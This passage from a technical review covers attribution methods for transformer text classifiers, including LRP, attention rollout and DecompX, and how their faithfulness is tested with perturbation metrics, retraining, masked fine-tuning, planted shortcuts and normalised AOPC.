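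Attention multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, the token vectors and the weights that mix them, so gradient times input can produce scores that don't add up to the output. For the product 2 × 3 = 6, the method gives 6 to each factor, or 12 in all. In softmax attention, the discrepancy depends on how strongly the token vectors vary together with the attention scores that set the weights. Some discrepancy is likely because the encoder computes those attention scores from the same vectors.

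Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size, causes a more severe break. Doubling every number in the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so the total of gradient times input falls nearly to zero. If the numbers have variance Var, the share that survives is

ε / (ε + Var),

where ε is now a small constant in the normalisation formula. With a variance of 1 and ε = 0.00001, only about one part in 100,000 is left. The individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative ones cancel. Each BERT layer contains two normalisations, which makes 24 across the layers of BERT-base and 48 in BERT-large.

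Ali and colleagues fix this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation's scaling factor as constants when computing the explanation. Both steps then become linear, and the epsilon rule applies to them. In code, this means blocking gradients at those two points and running gradient times input as usual, so the method takes no longer than before.

To test the repair, they started with a text made entirely of "unknown" tokens, restored the real tokens from highest-scored to lowest, and averaged the probability of the correct class across these steps, where a higher average is better.

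| Order from | SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.664 | 0.673 |
| Gradient times input | 0.847 | 0.920 |
| Attention repair only | 0.855 | 0.911 |
| Normalisation repair only | 0.907 | 0.935 |
| Both repairs | 0.908 | 0.939 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the normalisation repair. The fault recurs in every layer, so deeper encoders might benefit more, but the experiment did not vary depth.

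Because this version of LRP treats attention weights as constants, it leaves out a word's effect on them. In the film review, "but" may matter mainly through this effect, by steering attention towards the second half of the sentence. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an alternative called AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024. AttnLRP sends half of the relevance to the token vectors and half to the attention weights. To pass the second half back through the softmax, it approximates that function by a straight line around its current values. AttnLRP also takes little computation, and *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes a version of it in a single backward pass.

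"LRP" on a transformer can refer to several procedures. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that a 2022 version applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the feed-forward networks.

### LRP against leave-one-out

You et al. compared AttnLRP with Ali et al.'s version of LRP, which they call CP-LRP, on two BERT-base sentiment classifiers. To evaluate each method, they correlated its scores with leave-one-out scores within each text and averaged the correlations over the dataset. The leave-one-out scores measured how much masking a word changed the predicted class's raw score.

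They also ran a removal test. The "removal gap" in the table, where larger is better, is the model's average output when the lowest-scored tokens are removed first minus its average output when the highest-scored tokens are removed first.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Removal gap, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
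| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On the short SST texts, CP-LRP agrees with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP does. You et al. attribute this to the softmax step, where the linear approximation can miss the large effect of removing a token when attention is spread evenly.

They then switched off AttnLRP's softmax step in some layers only. On SST, switching it off in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, slightly above full CP-LRP, while switching it off in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and late layers cause most of the error. The IMDB results fit this less well, because switching it off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching it off in the first seven to nine.

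Leave-one-out is a questionable standard for comparison because it gives low scores to redundant words, and long reviews have many of them. On IMDB, its removal gap is less than half that of either LRP version, though part of this may be due to the test, which removed IMDB tokens in blocks of 16. On SST, AttnLRP has the lower correlation with leave-one-out but the larger removal gap. Agreement with leave-one-out can therefore help show where two methods differ, but it doesn't establish which one is more faithful.

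The near-zero correlations for Integrated Gradients also need some caution. You et al. rescaled each explanation to sum to 1, which reverses every sign if the original scores have a negative total. Averaging over such texts could hide real agreement. The rescaling can't explain the poor removal gaps as easily.

The same paper shows that AttnLRP can give different explanations for the same function. For example, if a network computes 2 × 3 × 4 by multiplying 2 by 3 first, the equal split gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. You et al. built two small attention networks for recognising handwritten digits that computed the same function in different orders, and AttnLRP's scores for the two correlated at only 0.79. Integrated Gradients gave identical scores, as it always must, because it uses only the function's gradients. Sarpong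 and Commey list LRP's standard rules as passing this test, which seems too generous for AttnLRP. However, the digit networks had no softmax. In a standard encoder, the softmax between the multiplications prevents this reordering.

### Attention weights and the dispute over them

Attention weights are the easiest internal numbers to use because the encoder already computes them. A common method is to average the weights over the attention heads in the last layer and take the row for the classification token. If "superb" has a weight of 0.3 in that row, the vector at its position made up 30% of the classification token's attention mixture.

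These scores are the same whichever class we want to explain. The encoder uses the attention weights to build the classification token's final vector h, and the classes only enter afterwards, in z = Wh + b. Explaining "negative" instead of "positive" changes which row of W matters, but not the attention weights. Attention weights are also never negative, so a high one for "thin" could mean that the word supported the prediction or counted against it. Modarressi and colleagues give an example from MNLI, the sentence-pair test, in which two methods that ignore the classification layer highlighted "or bolted". Those words had mattered for a different label from the one the model chose.

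Jain and Wallace made the best-known case against these scores in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that attention weights often did not match other measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce nearly the same prediction. If many sets of weights lead to the same output, it is hard to say that any one set explains it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to Sarpong and Commey's summary, they argue that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one, and that researchers should test whether a given pattern is plausible for the model.

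Both papers worked mainly with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer. The case for raw weights is even weaker in a transformer, because the vectors in upper layers already mix information from the whole text. Abnar and Zuidema (2020, *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*) trained a six-layer encoder to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They compared attention with the effect of blanking out each word. The rank correlation between the two was 0.69 in the first layer, −0.11 in the third and 0.29 in the last. Above the third layer, the weights were almost uniform. If the vectors at two positions hold similar information, moving attention from one to the other changes little, which would also explain Jain and Wallace's alternative weights.

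### Rollout and depth

Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced, follows the mixing back to the original tokens. A transformer layer adds its attention output to the vector that was already there, so rollout represents each layer by a matrix that is half attention and half identity:

M = 0.5A + 0.5I.

Multiplying these matrices from the last layer to the first gives a single table. Each row shows how much a final position draws on each input token, and the row for the classification token gives the word scores. On the verb task, this raised the last-layer correlation from 0.29 to 0.71.

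Results are much weaker on sentiment than on the verb task, which usually depends on one word. On DistilBERT, rollout's correlation with gradient scores was 0.13, against 0.09 for raw attention. You and colleagues found similarly low correlations on BERT-base, 0.08 and 0.04, though they measured against leave-one-out. One reason may be that rollout gives a lot of weight to the classification token and to punctuation, as it did in Kancharla's examples. Rollout also gives the same scores for every class, as *AtMan* (2023) and *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) note.

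Depth creates a further problem, and two tokens are enough to show it. Suppose every layer has the matrix

M = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]].

After one layer, token A's share is 0.9 in its own row and 0.2 in token B's row, a difference of 0.7. Each further layer multiplies this difference by 0.7.

| Layers | A's share in A's row | A's share in B's row | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.200 | 0.7 |
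| 4 | 0.747 | 0.507 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.671 | 0.657 | 0.014 |
| 24 | 0.6667 | 0.6665 | 0.0002 |

With 24 layers, the two rows are practically identical. A heat map would therefore be the same for every position and wouldn't show what the classification token in particular had used. It would still look informative, because A scores twice as high as B.

Real layers have many tokens, and their weights differ from layer to layer, so the speed will vary. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, measured it on encoders with 3 to 20 layers that predict a person's age from 72 blood measurements and similar variables. Their coefficient is 0 when all rows are identical and 1 when some pair of rows has no overlap. In the two-token example, it equals the difference in the last column.

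| Layers | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00076 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 |

The coefficient roughly halves with every layer. Uniform attention would halve it exactly, because only the identity half of M would then make the rows differ. Much of the measured rate may therefore come from the fixed 0.5 in rollout's formula. Encoders of every depth predicted age about equally well, so the convergence does not show that deeper models had lost information.

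Language encoders could converge faster or more slowly than these. Heads that make each token attend to itself slow convergence, while heads that make every token attend to the same punctuation mark speed it up. Still, any comparison of rollout on BERT-base and BERT-large reflects both a difference between the models and the effect of multiplying twice as many matrices.

There is little evidence on whether gradients also get noisier in deeper encoders, though it seems plausible. Ali and colleagues show that gradients describe a transformer only locally, but they don't measure whether this gets worse with depth. Biccari and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They trained each model three times and compared how a gradient method similar to Integrated Gradients ranked the 72 variables each time. These rankings agreed better between training runs than rollout's rankings, which correlated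 at about 0.65 to 0.80. But they averaged the scores over the dataset, which would hide noise in single explanations.

### DecompX

DecompX tries to fix rollout by tracking whole vectors. Rollout reduces the exchange between two tokens to one number per layer and loses what passed between them. Modarressi and colleagues instead split each token's vector into a sum with one part for every input token, and pass all the parts through the network separately:

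1. In the attention step, they mix the parts with the model's own attention weights.
2. In layer normalisation, they use the scaling factor of the complete vector for every part.
3. In the feed-forward network, they replace the curved activation function with a straight line through zero and the current value. If the parts 3 and 1 add up to an input of 4 and the function returns 2, the parts become 1.5 and 0.5.
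4. They divide the network's constant terms among the parts, with more going to parts that are large and point in a similar direction.
5. They pass the classification token's parts through the classification layer.

Each input token gets a positive or negative score for every class, and the token scores for a class add up to the model's raw score for that class.

Modarressi and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned BERT-base models by masking the highest-scored tokens and measuring how much the predicted class's probability fell on average. GlobEnc and ALTI are earlier methods that use rollout with better scores for each layer.

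| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient times input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

DecompX performed best on all four datasets. Keeping only the 10% of SST-2 tokens that DecompX scored highest lowered the model's accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for the best of the older vector-tracking methods and 15.6 for the best gradient method.

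The comparison probably overstates the advantage over gradient methods. The test scored words for those methods by vector length, which has no sign, so a word that opposed the prediction could rank near the top. Masking such a word raises the probability of the predicted class. Leaving out the classification layer, which supplies DecompX's signs, hurt its results more than leaving out the feed-forward networks or the constants.

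Like CP-LRP, DecompX treats the attention weights as fixed, so it gives "but" no credit for its effect on those weights. When the scaling factors and activation slopes are also fixed, the network is linear for that one text, and tracing contributions forwards, as DecompX does, gives the same result as passing relevance backwards, as CP-LRP does, apart from the constant terms.

Tracking forwards takes far more memory. For a text of 512 tokens, every position needs 512 parts, or about 200 million numbers per layer in BERT-base and 270 million in BERT-large. The feed-forward networks temporarily need four times as many. Modarressi and colleagues tested only base-size encoders, saying they lacked the resources to include larger language models such as GPT-2 and T5.

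## How is faithfulness tested?

Researchers have no correct word scores to compare an explanation against, so they change the text and check whether the classifier responds as the scores imply. If "superb" has the highest score in a review, the probability of the predicted class should fall sharply without that word and stay high when few other words remain.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

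DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined the two standard measures. Let p(x) be the probability of the predicted class for the full text x, and let r be the words with the highest scores. Then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction weakens when the highlighted words are removed, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words alone are nearly enough to produce the prediction. Either score is negative when removing words makes the model more confident in its original prediction.

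Both values depend on how many words r contains, so DeYoung and colleagues average over several sizes of r. They call the result the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

AOPC = 1/(K + 1) × Σ_k [p(x) − p(x without r_k)], for k from 0 to K.

Here r_0 is empty and each later set is larger. ERASER uses five later sets, containing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. These steps suit long documents, but 1% of a 20-word sentence is a fifth of a word, so removing one word at a time makes more sense for short texts.

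Suppose a method ranks the words of "The acting is superb" in the order "superb", "acting", "is", "the". The probabilities below are invented.

| Words removed | Left after removing highest-scored first | Probability | Fall | Left after removing lowest-scored first | Probability | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The acting is superb | 0.95 | 0 | The acting is superb | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | The acting is | 0.60 | 0.35 | acting is superb | 0.94 | 0.01 |
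| 2 | The is | 0.55 | 0.40 | acting superb | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 3 | The | 0.52 | 0.43 | superb | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 4 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 | (nothing) | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The comprehensiveness of the top word is 0.35, and the AOPC is (0 + 0.35 + 0.40 + 0.43 + 0.45)/5 = 0.33.

Sufficiency has two versions. DeYoung et al. keep only the top-scored words, so the sufficiency of "superb" is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Other researchers remove the lowest-scored words first and average the falls, which gives 0.53/5 = 0.11. Most of that 0.11 comes from the last row, where every word has been removed regardless of the ranking. The "removal gap" in You et al.'s comparison of LRP methods is comprehensiveness minus this lowest-first sufficiency, calculated from raw class scores.

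DeYoung and colleagues compared three ways of scoring words on a BERT classifier with an extra recurrent network on top. They reported the results as AOPC (area over the perturbation curve) values, including sufficiency, which measures how the model's prediction changes when only the highest-scoring words are kept.

| Scores from | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Sufficiency, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, sentence pairs | Sufficiency, sentence pairs |
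|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradients | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random numbers | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

The random row is important. On sentence pairs, keeping the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than keeping random words. LIME came first on both measures here and on the three other datasets where they used BERT. However, LIME chooses its words by removing words and recording the output, which is also how the test works, so it has an advantage. (The range of possible AOPC values also differs between models, so these numbers can rank methods on one model but not one model against another.)

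### The broken-text objection

Faithfulness tests that remove words create the same kind of unnatural text as LIME and SHAP. When the probability falls to 0.55 for "The is", the cause could be that "superb" and "acting" are missing or that the remaining text is unnatural.

Encoders have this problem. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa in the usual way and then replaced every token with the mask token. This left only the length of the text, so a classifier could do no better than choose the most common label every time. RoBERTa did worse, so its predictions for heavily masked texts were partly arbitrary.

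Comparing a method with random removal helps because random removal also breaks the text, but the control is imperfect because the two may break it in different ways. For example, removing the top-scored words may leave only "the", "is" and "but", while random removal leaves a mixture of words.

One remedy is to replace words with the mask token instead of deleting them. This requires almost no extra computation and preserves the length of the text and the positions of the other words. The pre-training inputs for BERT and RoBERTa also included the token, but in a much smaller share of positions than a faithfulness test may mask. Fine-tuning normally leaves it out, so the model may lose the ability to handle it. Madsen and colleagues checked for this with a statistical test that compares a model's internal vectors for masked texts with those for validation texts. After ordinary fine-tuning,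 RoBERTa-base did not consistently pass the test.

### Retraining after removal

Another remedy is to train a new model on the altered texts, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced this test for image models under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain". On text, it works like this:

1. Score every token in the training and test texts.
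2. Mask the top 10% in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, and compare the results with random masking.

Masking the words that a faithful method picks out should lower accuracy more than masking random words. But suppose a review reads "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful method might pick out "great", and the new model could still get the label from "liked". Accuracy would then stay high even though the explanation was right.

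Madsen, Meade and colleagues fixed this with Recursive ROAR in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (2021). After each round of retraining, they recalculate the scores with the new model before masking more tokens. Once "great" is masked, the new model relies on "liked", so a faithful method gives "liked" a high score and it is masked next. They tested Recursive ROAR on an artificial task with 16 input features, four of which carried the same useful information. Unlike ordinary ROAR, it removed the features in the ideal order. On RoBERTa-base and a recurrent network, no method was consistently the most faithful. Integrated Gradients was rarely worth using, given that it took about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient.

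The main drawback of retraining is the number of runs it requires. Testing four methods and a random order at nine masking levels, with five runs each, takes 5 × 9 × 5 = 225 training runs for one encoder and one dataset. The retrained models also differ from the classifier being explained. If the choice of masked words depends on the label, a new model can learn to predict the label from the pattern of masks.

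A good ROAR score also doesn't prove that a method reflects the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a simple counterexample. If the label always equals the first of two features, a procedure that always removes the first feature gets a perfect score without using any model. In the paper's image experiments, blurring the score maps improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, although blurring cannot add information about the classifier. Masking a random rectangle covering 30% of each bird photo cut accuracy to 44%, compared with 73% for masking the same number of scattered pixels. Something similar might happen in text if masking a whole phrase lowers accuracy more than masking the same number of separate words, but these experiments did not test that.

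### Partial masking

*Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) randomly sets some of the numbers in each word's embedding to zero instead of removing whole words. The word's importance score determines the share set to zero. If "superb" has a score of 0.9 in BERT-base, the sufficiency test keeps about 691 of its 768 numbers, and the comprehensiveness test keeps about 77. This method uses the scores themselves as well as their order, and it doesn't require choosing how many words to remove.

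They also divide each fall by the fall for an input of all zeros. In the four-word example, if the zero input gives the same 0.50 as the empty text, the largest fall is 0.45. Normalised comprehensiveness for the top word is 0.35/0.45 = 0.78. They reverse sufficiency so that higher is better, which gives 1 − 0.05/0.45 = 0.89. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also divides each result by the result for random scores, so anything above 1 is better than random.

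Zhao and Aletras checked whether partial masking is a better test by counting how often each metric rated a real explanation above random scores for the same text.

| Metric | Whole words | Partial masking |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.394 | 0.529 |
| Sufficiency (keep-only) | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Partial masking did better, but these results are poor. Without ties, random guessing would score 0.5. The formula counts a tie as a failure, and both metrics treat any rise in probability as a fall of zero, which makes ties more likely. Values below 0.5 therefore do not necessarily mean that the metrics rated random scores above the explanations. It is also unclear whether the poor results are due to the metrics or the explanations.

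Partial masking still produces unnatural input, because a half-erased embedding corresponds to no word, although many models train with a milder form of the same random erasure. It can also favour methods that give every word a high score. A method that gives every word 0.9 does not distinguish between them, yet it keeps 90% of the text in the sufficiency test. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to a power chosen to give every method the same average. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.09 into 0.9 and 0.3, which raises the average from 0.45 to 0.6. They tested the correction on text generators, and no method was best overall under the corrected sufficiency test.

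### Fine-tuning on masked text

A more direct solution is to include masked text in the training data. Madsen and colleagues (2023) leave half of each training batch intact and mask a random share of each text in the other half, from none to all of it. Accuracy on complete texts did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, and the masked texts consistently passed the statistical test. Training took roughly twice as many passes through the data, but the model had to be trained only once instead of hundreds of times.

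The faithfulness test then follows Recursive ROAR without the retraining. Its score is the area between the accuracy curves for random masking and for the method's own masking order. A score of 100% means accuracy dropped at once to its level for fully masked text, and a negative score means the method did worse than random. These are the results for RoBERTa-base on short film reviews (SST-2):

| Method | Masked fine-tuning | Recursive ROAR |
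|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 40% | 26% |
| Gradient times input, signed | −12% | – |
| Gradient times input, absolute value | 24% | 19% |
| Integrated Gradients, signed | 106% | – |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute value | 45% | 33% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171% | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute value | 55% | – |
| Search for the most damaging order | 187% | – |

Signed methods can score above 100% because they first remove the words that support the label and leave the ones that oppose it. This can push the classifier to the wrong label, so that it does worse than it would with no information. Comparing signed scores directly with absolute ones would therefore be unfair.

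The top two results are also partly circular, because leave-one-out measures the effect of masking, as the test does, and the search looks for the order that gives the best test result. Still, the model can now handle an input with one token masked, so there is good reason to expect leave-one-out to be more accurate here than on an ordinary encoder. Madsen and colleagues could not measure that improvement because, by their own argument, the test is invalid on an ordinary encoder.

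For the same reason, this approach can't assess an existing classifier that was fine-tuned in the usual way, only a replacement for it.

### Planted shortcuts

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, take a different approach and create a case where they know the answer. They add artificial examples to a real dataset, enough to make it 20% larger, and put special tokens in them that determine the label. They used three kinds of shortcut:

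- **Single token:** one token means "positive" and another means "negative".
- **Token in context:** the same tokens count only if a third token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and their order decides the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also added one of the tokens to some ordinary examples without changing the labels, so that its presence alone did not determine the label.

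On new texts containing the shortcut, classifiers trained on the mixed data were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained only on the original data got 50%, the same as guessing. This shows that the classifiers trained on the mixed data had learned the shortcut, so the planted tokens must have driven their predictions. The test score is precision, the share of planted tokens that an explainability method puts at the top of its ranking.

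| Method, on SST-2 | BERT, single token | BERT, token in context | BERT, ordered pair | Recurrent network, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Gradients, mask-token baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | – |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

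Gradient length, the simplest method, was nearly perfect on BERT and poor on the recurrent network. Gradient times input showed the opposite pattern. A method that works on one architecture may therefore fail on another, even when the shortcut and the data are the same.

On BERT, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gave exactly the same results as gradient times input, even with 1,000 steps. Layer normalisation probably explains this. BERT normalises each embedding before the first layer, so shrinking the embedding towards zero changes almost nothing until the very end of the path, and every step ranks the words the same way.

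Planted shortcuts avoid the objection about broken text because the method explains complete texts that resemble the training data. But they test only whether a method can find a simple shortcut that overrides everything else. The prediction for an ordinary review may depend on many words at once, and a method that finds one decisive token could still misjudge how much each of those words contributed. Bastings and colleagues ran each experiment only once, and they warn that results may differ for models of another size or depth.

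### The choice of replacement

In the planted-shortcut experiments, LIME found 88% of the token-in-context shortcuts on SST-2 when it replaced words with the unknown-word token, but only 62% when it used the mask token. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because BERT's fine-tuning never uses the mask token. The choice of replacement matters just as much when the faithfulness test itself replaces words.

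In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tested more than 15 attribution methods on an image classifier by replacing the top-scored pixels and recording how fast the output fell. The ranking of the methods changed substantially depending on what replaced the pixels, such as zeros, averages or noise.

They also proved that this happens with a simple linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose one input is 10 with a weight of 1, and another is 1 with a weight of 5. Setting the first to zero changes the output by 10, and setting the second to zero changes it by 5, so gradient times input, which ranks the first input higher, scores better on a test that uses zeros. Adding the same amount of noise to either input changes the output in proportion to that input's weight, so the plain gradient, which ranks the second input higher, scores better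 on a test that uses noise. Both rankings are correct, because the first measures the effect of setting each input to zero and the second measures the effect of changing each input by the same amount.

A good replacement should remove information and still leave a natural input. None of the standard replacements that Picard and colleagues tried did both, and those that removed more information produced less natural images. The reverse test, which starts from a blank image and restores the top-scored pixels, gave more stable rankings. But 80% of its score came from the stage where the image was still far from anything in the training data, so the stability of the rankings was not evidence that they were accurate.

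Researchers who test text classifiers also replace words in different ways. Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Differences like these are one likely cause. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), another image study, measures this effect directly by varying the replacement and recording how much the faithfulness scores change.

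### Faithful to which changes?

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) defines faithfulness for a given model and a given set of changes. An attribution is faithful if its scores predict the effect of each change to within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on changes of that kind.

The earlier "not bad" example illustrates the first condition. Suppose the classifier was trained on masked text, so that the second condition holds, and suppose we predict the effect of masking several words by adding their scores.

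| Words masked | Actual fall | Predicted by leave-one-out | Predicted by Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| "bad" | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| both | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, leave-one-out is faithful when one word is masked but badly wrong when both are. The Shapley values are faithful only when both words are masked. Under this definition, calling either method faithful makes no sense without specifying the change.

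The definition also rules out most of the tests above for ordinary encoders, which were never trained on heavily altered text. Masked fine-tuning meets the second condition. The 2026 work extends that idea to pre-training, but it tests models that generate text rather than encoder classifiers.

### Tests on more than one size

Researchers have run few of these tests on encoders of different sizes. The Recursive ROAR experiments used only one encoder, RoBERTa-base, and the planted-shortcut experiments used a single BERT model. Zhao and Aletras used BERT, RoBERTa and SciBERT, a version of BERT for scientific text, but mostly on different datasets, so differences in their results could come from either the model or the task. Researchers have also measured the comprehensiveness of LIME on DeBERTaV3, a newer encoder family.

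Masked fine-tuning is the exception among the remedies because Madsen and colleagues applied it to both RoBERTa-base, which has 12 layers, and RoBERTa-large, which has 24 layers and is also wider. On two artificial reasoning tasks, training sometimes failed to converge for RoBERTa-large, in up to three of five runs, but not for RoBERTa-base. Madsen and colleagues think better training settings would fix this. For now, a low faithfulness score for RoBERTa-large on those tasks could reflect a failed training run.

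## Can faithfulness scores be compared between models?

Raw comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores are a poor way to compare encoders because each encoder has its own range of possible scores. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) shows that a perfect explanation can score much lower on one model than on another, and proposes rescaling each score by the best and worst values possible for that model and text.

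### Perfect explanations with unequal scores

Their first example uses two linear models. Each has four inputs, which can stand for four words that are present (1) or absent (0):

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1 when all four words are present. Each word contributes exactly its weight, so the weights are the correct explanation scores. The table shows how far the output falls when we remove words in the order of these scores.

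| Words removed | f₁, highest first | f₁, lowest first | f₂, highest first | f₂, lowest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.35 |

The highest-first average is comprehensiveness, and the lowest-first average is sufficiency. Edin and colleagues leave out the step with no words removed, so they divide by four here instead of five. Both explanations are perfect, so the second model does better on both measures only because it relies mostly on one word. This reliance may be a good property, but Edin and colleagues argue that researchers should measure it separately.

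Interactions between words also change the range. The next two models use OR, which needs at least one word of a pair, and AND, which needs both:

f₃ = 0.7(x₁ OR x₂) + 0.3(x₃ OR x₄)

f₄ = 0.7(x₁ AND x₂) + 0.3(x₃ AND x₄)

The OR model behaves like the earlier classifier that relied on both "superb" and "excellent". Removing one word of a pair has no effect, so even the most damaging removal order starts slowly, with falls of 0, 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0. In the AND model, removing one word disables its pair, so the most damaging order produces falls of 0.7, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0.

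| Model | Lowest possible AOPC | Highest possible AOPC |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, reliance spread over several words | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂, reliance mostly on one word | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| f₃, OR | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| f₄, AND | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the AND model gets a higher comprehensiveness score than the best possible ranking for the OR model.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues' correction places each score between the two limits:

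normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

This is the version in the paper's algorithm. The printed equation subtracts the highest value in the numerator instead, which would make every score zero or negative. The reported scores are positive, so the equation is almost certainly a misprint.

The words in the "not bad" example can be removed in only two orders. Removing "not" lowers the probability by 0.7 and removing both words lowers it by 0.3, so starting with "not" gives an AOPC of 0.50. Removing "bad" lowers the probability by 0.4, so starting with "bad" gives an AOPC of 0.35. This is the lowest comprehensiveness possible for this text, so its normalised value is 0, although 0.35 might look respectable on its own.

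An older correction would not have helped with the four toy models. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, divided each fall by the fall for an empty text, an idea Zhao and Aletras later used too. This helps when a classifier favours one class by default. One of Carton and colleagues' classifiers labelled an empty comment as harmless, so highlighting no words appeared to be a perfectly sufficient explanation for that label. But each toy model's output falls from 1 to 0 when all four words are missing, so the correction divides every score by 1 and leaves the differences unchanged.

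To find the exact limits, Edin and colleagues try every order. A 12-word text has 479 million orders, although it has only 4,096 different masked versions, so a program that stores the outputs needs far fewer passes through the model than orders. Even that becomes impractical for long texts. For those they use beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial orders:

1. Start with an empty order.
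2. Extend each order in the beam by every word it does not yet contain. Mask those words, run the model and add the fall in output to the order's running total.
3. Keep the B orders with the highest totals, where B is the beam size.
4. Repeat until the orders include every word, then divide the best total by the number of words. This estimates the upper limit.
5. Run the search again, keeping the lowest totals, to estimate the lower limit.

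A small beam can miss the true limit. On the OR model, removing any single word changes nothing, so a search with a beam of one picks its first word arbitrarily. If it starts with x₃, it removes x₄ next for an immediate gain of 0.3 and ends with an AOPC of 0.40 instead of 0.60. Edin and colleagues therefore start with a beam of one and keep doubling it until the limits stay nearly the same twice in a row.

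### Results for twelve models

Edin and colleagues tested twelve public models based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and GPT-2. The models' developers had fine-tuned each on one of five datasets: Yelp, IMDB and SST-2 for sentiment, AG-News for news topics and SNLI for whether one sentence follows from another. Edin and colleagues applied eight attribution methods: last-layer attention, DecompX, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which also works backwards through the network), LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out. They tested the sentiment models on all three sentiment datasets and computed exact limits for Yelp and SST-2 texts of up to 12 words.

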